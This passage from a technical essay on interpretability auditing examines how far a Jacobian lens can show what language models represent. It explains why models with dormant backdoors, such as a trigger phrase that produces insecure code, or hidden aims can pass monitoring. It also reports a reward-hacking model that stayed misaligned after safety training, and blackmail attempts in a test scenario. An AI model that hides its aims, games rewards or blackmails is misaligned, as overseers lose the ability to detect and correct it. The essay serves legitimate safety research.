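| Absent | No | There is nothing to remove | A prompt that openly supplies the information, to check that the method can detect it |
| Present but unused here | Yes | No | A task that needs the information |
| Used but not in a reportable form | Yes | Yes | A direct question about it |
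| Dormant | Not on this prompt | Not on this prompt | A prompt that contains the trigger |

The first and last rows can look identical on the prompt under study, however closely the auditor inspects its activations.

An automated investigator ran into this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian, and the investigator had to judge whether the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the prompt, before the word "vodka" appeared. It found no words specific to Russia in the lens's lists there, so it answered "No". The natural-language autoencoder, which supplied the reference answers for this test, had indicated the opposite, so one of the two tools was wrong. The investigator had seen only the top 25 words at a single layer. It could have reported that those lists contained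 no words specific to Russia, but that was weak evidence that the model had no such representation.

### Information that models use without the lens showing it

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after two questions. For one, the model had to give the next word, which it can get right only if it is sensitive to some property of the text. For the other, it had to name that property.

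When the model was asked for the next word in a passage that called for an adjective, it gave "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the lens's top ten words anywhere in the passage. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. In a passage about past events, "past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it had to continue the text. The pattern was similar for British spelling, register, grammatical number and tone.

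The passage was the same both times, so the difference in the lens readout must come from the question. The model's next words fitted the tense or part of speech in every case, so the model was using the property even when the label was missing from the readout. An auditor who concluded from the missing "past" that the model had not registered the tense would have been wrong.

A related experiment measured such properties with a probe. The researchers built the probe by taking the difference between average activations on sentences with and without the property, then removing its J-space part so that the probe couldn't rely on the lens's word directions. Real past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations but left "past" far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine a property that the text didn't have usually raised the property's name in the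 lens's ranking but barely changed the probe's reading. The lens can therefore miss a property that the text has and list one that the text lacks.

Line length is a clearer case because the researchers also intervened. The model continued passages with a fixed line width and broke its lines at about the right column, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties, the line breaks didn't move. When they asked the model how long a line was, the lens showed numbers at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model could report the count on request, but while it was only breaking lines, it used the count in a form that the lens didn't read and the swap didn't affect. Someone monitoring ordinary traffic would see the model only breaking lines, with no count visible in the lens.

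A model seems to need little of what the lens detects for much of its routine work. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to near zero, but scores on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed.

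### What the J-space swaps establish about report

The experiments on naming a sport or another item measured how much of a concept's representation the lens covers. To get a vector for each concept, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then found the combination of 16 word directions closest to the vector. This combination, the vector's J-space part, typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance.

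The table shows how often swapping each part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space parts of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to pass through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values in every layer, the remainder's effect fell to zero. Without that restriction, later layers could apparently turn the remainder back into a word direction.

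This is good evidence that the model's one-word reports depend almost entirely on the J-space part of a representation. But the 88% is partly built into the method, because the lens defines a word's direction by its tendency to make the model say that word, and the task was to say it. The researchers also scaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is √0.065 ≈ 0.25 times as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is about 0.97 times as long. Equal scaling therefore enlarges the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder, so the result may not reflect what each part contributes at its natural size.

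A second test is less circular because the answer differs from the swapped concept. In 90 two-step questions, the model had to work out an unstated concept, such as a country, and then answer a question about it. Swapping the J-space part of that concept produced the answer that fit the new concept in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers again held the word directions fixed. Information outside the J-space at one layer can therefore still reach the answer by entering the J-space later, so an auditor should read all the middle layers before calling a readout empty.

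Neither test shows that the remainder has no effect on the model's behavior. It could affect choices that nobody asked the model to report, as the character count affected where it broke lines.

### Dormant behaviour

Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Let T be the strength of the trigger in an activation, and let c be 1 if the request is for code. M is the logit of an insecure line minus the logit of a secure one:

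$$M = 8c\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(T - 0.5) - 2.$$

The first term is zero until T passes 0.5. For a coding request:

| Prompt | T | M | Gradient for c | Gradient for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resembles the trigger | 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains the trigger | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

On the ordinary prompt, both gradients are correctly zero, since no very small change would have an effect. Averaging over many texts hardly helps, because if one coding request in a thousand contains the trigger, the average gradient for T is only 0.008. Patching and integrated gradients between two ordinary prompts also give zero, because the trigger is missing at both ends.

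Ordinary saturation is easier to deal with, because the auditor already has two prompts and can make the full change from one to the other. With a dormant behaviour, the auditor doesn't have the second prompt and has to guess the trigger to find it. Comparing the model's weights with those of an earlier version, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, avoids the guessing but requires access to the earlier version.

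A real example may be Anthropic's reward-hacking model, which was still misaligned as a coding agent after safety training. An auditor who tested it only on chat prompts would have seen good behaviour and no deception words in the lens, and might have approved it. Its trigger is an entire kind of task, which is much easier to guess than a secret phrase.

### Why Anthropic does not consider the lens sufficient

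Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as an addition to other auditing methods, but they don't claim that it is enough for monitoring or that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. One reason is that well-practised computations can bypass the J-space, so a misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might too. Another is that a plan may depend on a concept with no single-token name. They also can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

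Their experiments also suggest a practical reason, which is that concepts don't stay in the lens for long. At any comma in a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words the model had read so far were in the lens's top 25 across all the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer. In another list, eight animals filled the lens with animal words, and then a single colour displaced most of them.

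Difficult tasks can also displace other content. In one test, the model copied a sentence while holding a concept in mind and silently doing arithmetic. At tokens where either the concept or the arithmetic answer was in the top ten, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that took the two from separate prompts.

An auditor who reads the lens at only one position, chosen in advance, gets fewer false alarms but may miss something that appeared a few words earlier.

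### How little a weak negative result changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a hidden aim after a detector has found nothing. Let p be the probability before the test, s the detection rate among models with such an aim, and f the false-alarm rate among models without one. Then

$$P(\text{aim}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and that a detector finds 30% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would find nothing in 70 models with a hidden aim and in 855 without one. A negative result would therefore lower the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 7.6% (70/925).

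| Invented detection rate | Probability of a hidden aim after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |

In the first row, the detector flags models with and without an aim equally often, so its result is not evidence about whether a model has one. When an aim is dormant, this row applies to every prompt that lacks the trigger.

Repeating the test helps only if each run has an independent chance of detecting the aim. At a detection rate of 30%, three independent negative results would lower the probability to 4.3%. But if the detector missed the aim because the lens has no word for it, more tests of the same kind would add almost nothing.

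Now suppose that half of the 100 hidden aims are dormant on every prompt the auditor tries, and that the detector finds all the others. After a negative result, the probability of a hidden aim is still 5.5%, and more prompts without the trigger can't reduce it. Since detection rates on planted secrets range from nearly perfect to chance, an auditor should show how the conclusion changes across plausible rates, including rates that allow for dormant aims.

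### What it takes to show that a model knows but does not say

A model that knows a fact should be able to give it when asked in other ways. Claiming that the model knew the fact when it gave a particular answer also requires that the fact was active on that prompt and that the model represented it as the right answer. A related word can appear in the lens for other reasons. Calling the fact "suppressed" adds the causal claim that something in the model kept it out of the answer.

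Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested these ideas on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They framed each of 25 facts falsely in five ways. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model was wrong on one to four of the 25 facts, depending on the framing. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model answered as if it were true for 18 of them. This contrast is the best evidence that the model knows most of these facts, and it doesn't require a lens.

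The model made 29 errors. In 25 of them, the true word ("Paris" in the example) was among the Jacobian lens's top ten at some layer between 61% and 94% of the way through the model. Davide and Collovà classify these 25 answers as suppressed.

The readout alone doesn't justify that label. Any mention of the capital of France might bring "Paris" into the lens, whether or not the model detected the mistake. On a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens showed several competing painters in an early layer, so the true name could be one of several candidates. The study gives no false-positive rate for the lens. Researchers could measure it by asking the model for the population of "London, a city with many visitors from France" and counting how often "Paris" still appears. It would also help to know how often an equally related wrong answer, such as "Lyon", reaches the top ten.

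Davide and Collovà also tested the causal part of the claim by removing various directions from the model's activations and regenerating the 25 answers.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| The false word | 11 | 22 |
| A random direction | 0 | 7 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| The true word | 0 | 12 |
| A probe for whether the premise is true | 0 | 3 |

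Removing the false word's direction also made three answers worse. The controls are good evidence that this particular direction helps maintain the false answer, and that disturbing the model in some other way isn't enough to correct it.

However, Nanda's objection to the blackmail ablation applies here too, because the model may have become less able to write the false word. When Davide and Collovà removed the true word's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the true word disappeared from 99 answers, leaving phrases such as "an Italian artist named Italian painter". If the model can no longer write "London", it may choose the next most likely city. That could be "Paris" because the model knows the fact, which wouldn't show that "Paris" was being held back. Banning the false word from the output, without changing the activations, would test this.

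Trying the removal on the four errors where the true word was not readable would also help. If those answers improved about as often as the others, the readout would be of little use for identifying which errors come from suppressed knowledge, although four cases would be too few to settle this.

The probe reached 77% accuracy on new facts, yet removing its direction corrected no answers. Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to decode a concept doesn't imply that it causally controls the answer. That is true in general, but their result doesn't establish that the decoded information had no effect here. They removed the direction only between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, while the probe was most accurate at 32%. The information could already have had its effect by then, or the model could use it through other directions.

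The evidence therefore indicates that when Minerva-7B accepts a presupposed falsehood, the true word is often readable in its activations, and the false word's direction helps to sustain the error. This evidence doesn't yet show that the model recognised the truth and held it back in any particular answer.

Another part of the study shows how uninformative a missing signal can be in a small sample. The researchers paired risky prompts with similar harmless ones and used the lens to measure whether the model leaned more towards words of caution on the risky ones. For deception and manipulation, the average difference was −0.22, not significantly different from zero. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 1.2. The two categories with a clear effect averaged −1.1 and −1.0, both within that interval, so deception and manipulation could have an effect of similar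 size. Davide and Collovà warn against reading such results as evidence of no effect.

### No sign of disbelief in false facts

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger used a missing signal as evidence of belief. They trained Qwen3-8B on almost 500,000 synthetic documents, most written as though a false fact were true, and put the matching fact in a special tag before each one. They wanted the model to treat any fact in the tag as true, including facts it hadn't seen in training. To look for hidden disbelief, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words that express falsehood. The table shows the average count at the end of the tag.

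| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The first row shows that the method can detect disbelief in the original model, which makes this negative result much more informative than an empty readout alone. But training might have changed the activations so much that the original model's lens could no longer read them. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the counts for true and false facts still differed by at most 0.004.

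Alternatively, the training may have removed the model's tendency to say "false" without removing everything else that distinguishes a false fact from a true one. The lens measures what an activation disposes the model to say, and the training taught the model to write as if tagged facts were true. The count of these words also fell for a separate set of false statements placed in the prompt without the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Either the trained models doubt false statements less in general, or the count has become a less sensitive measure of doubt.

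The behavioural evidence is mixed. The researchers asked the model about each false fact, asked whether it was sure, and then told it that authoritative references said the opposite. The original model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. The figure was 55% for a version given further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for asserting the fact without mentioning the tag. Training made the model defend the facts more, but it still gave them up about half the time. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, since a model may also abandon a true belief under pressure. A fair comparison would apply the same pressure to true facts.

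Before reinforcement learning, the lens didn't predict which facts the model would defend. The correlation between a fact's falsehood count and how often the model defended it was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.26). This may be partly because nearly all the counts were close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model defended facts with higher counts less often, as one would expect if the count measured doubt.

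The readout supports the claim that the trained model no longer tends towards words for falsehood when it reads a tagged fact, but it doesn't establish that the model believes the fact. Sutradhar and Roger explicitly don't claim that the model believes tagged facts about its own situation, for which they measured only behaviour. Auditors would be especially interested in such facts, because they might want to convince a model that a test is a real deployment. In the blackmail scenario, a tagged statement that the deployment was real made no clear difference. The trained 27-billion-parameter model attempted blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with the statement and 13 of 120 without it.
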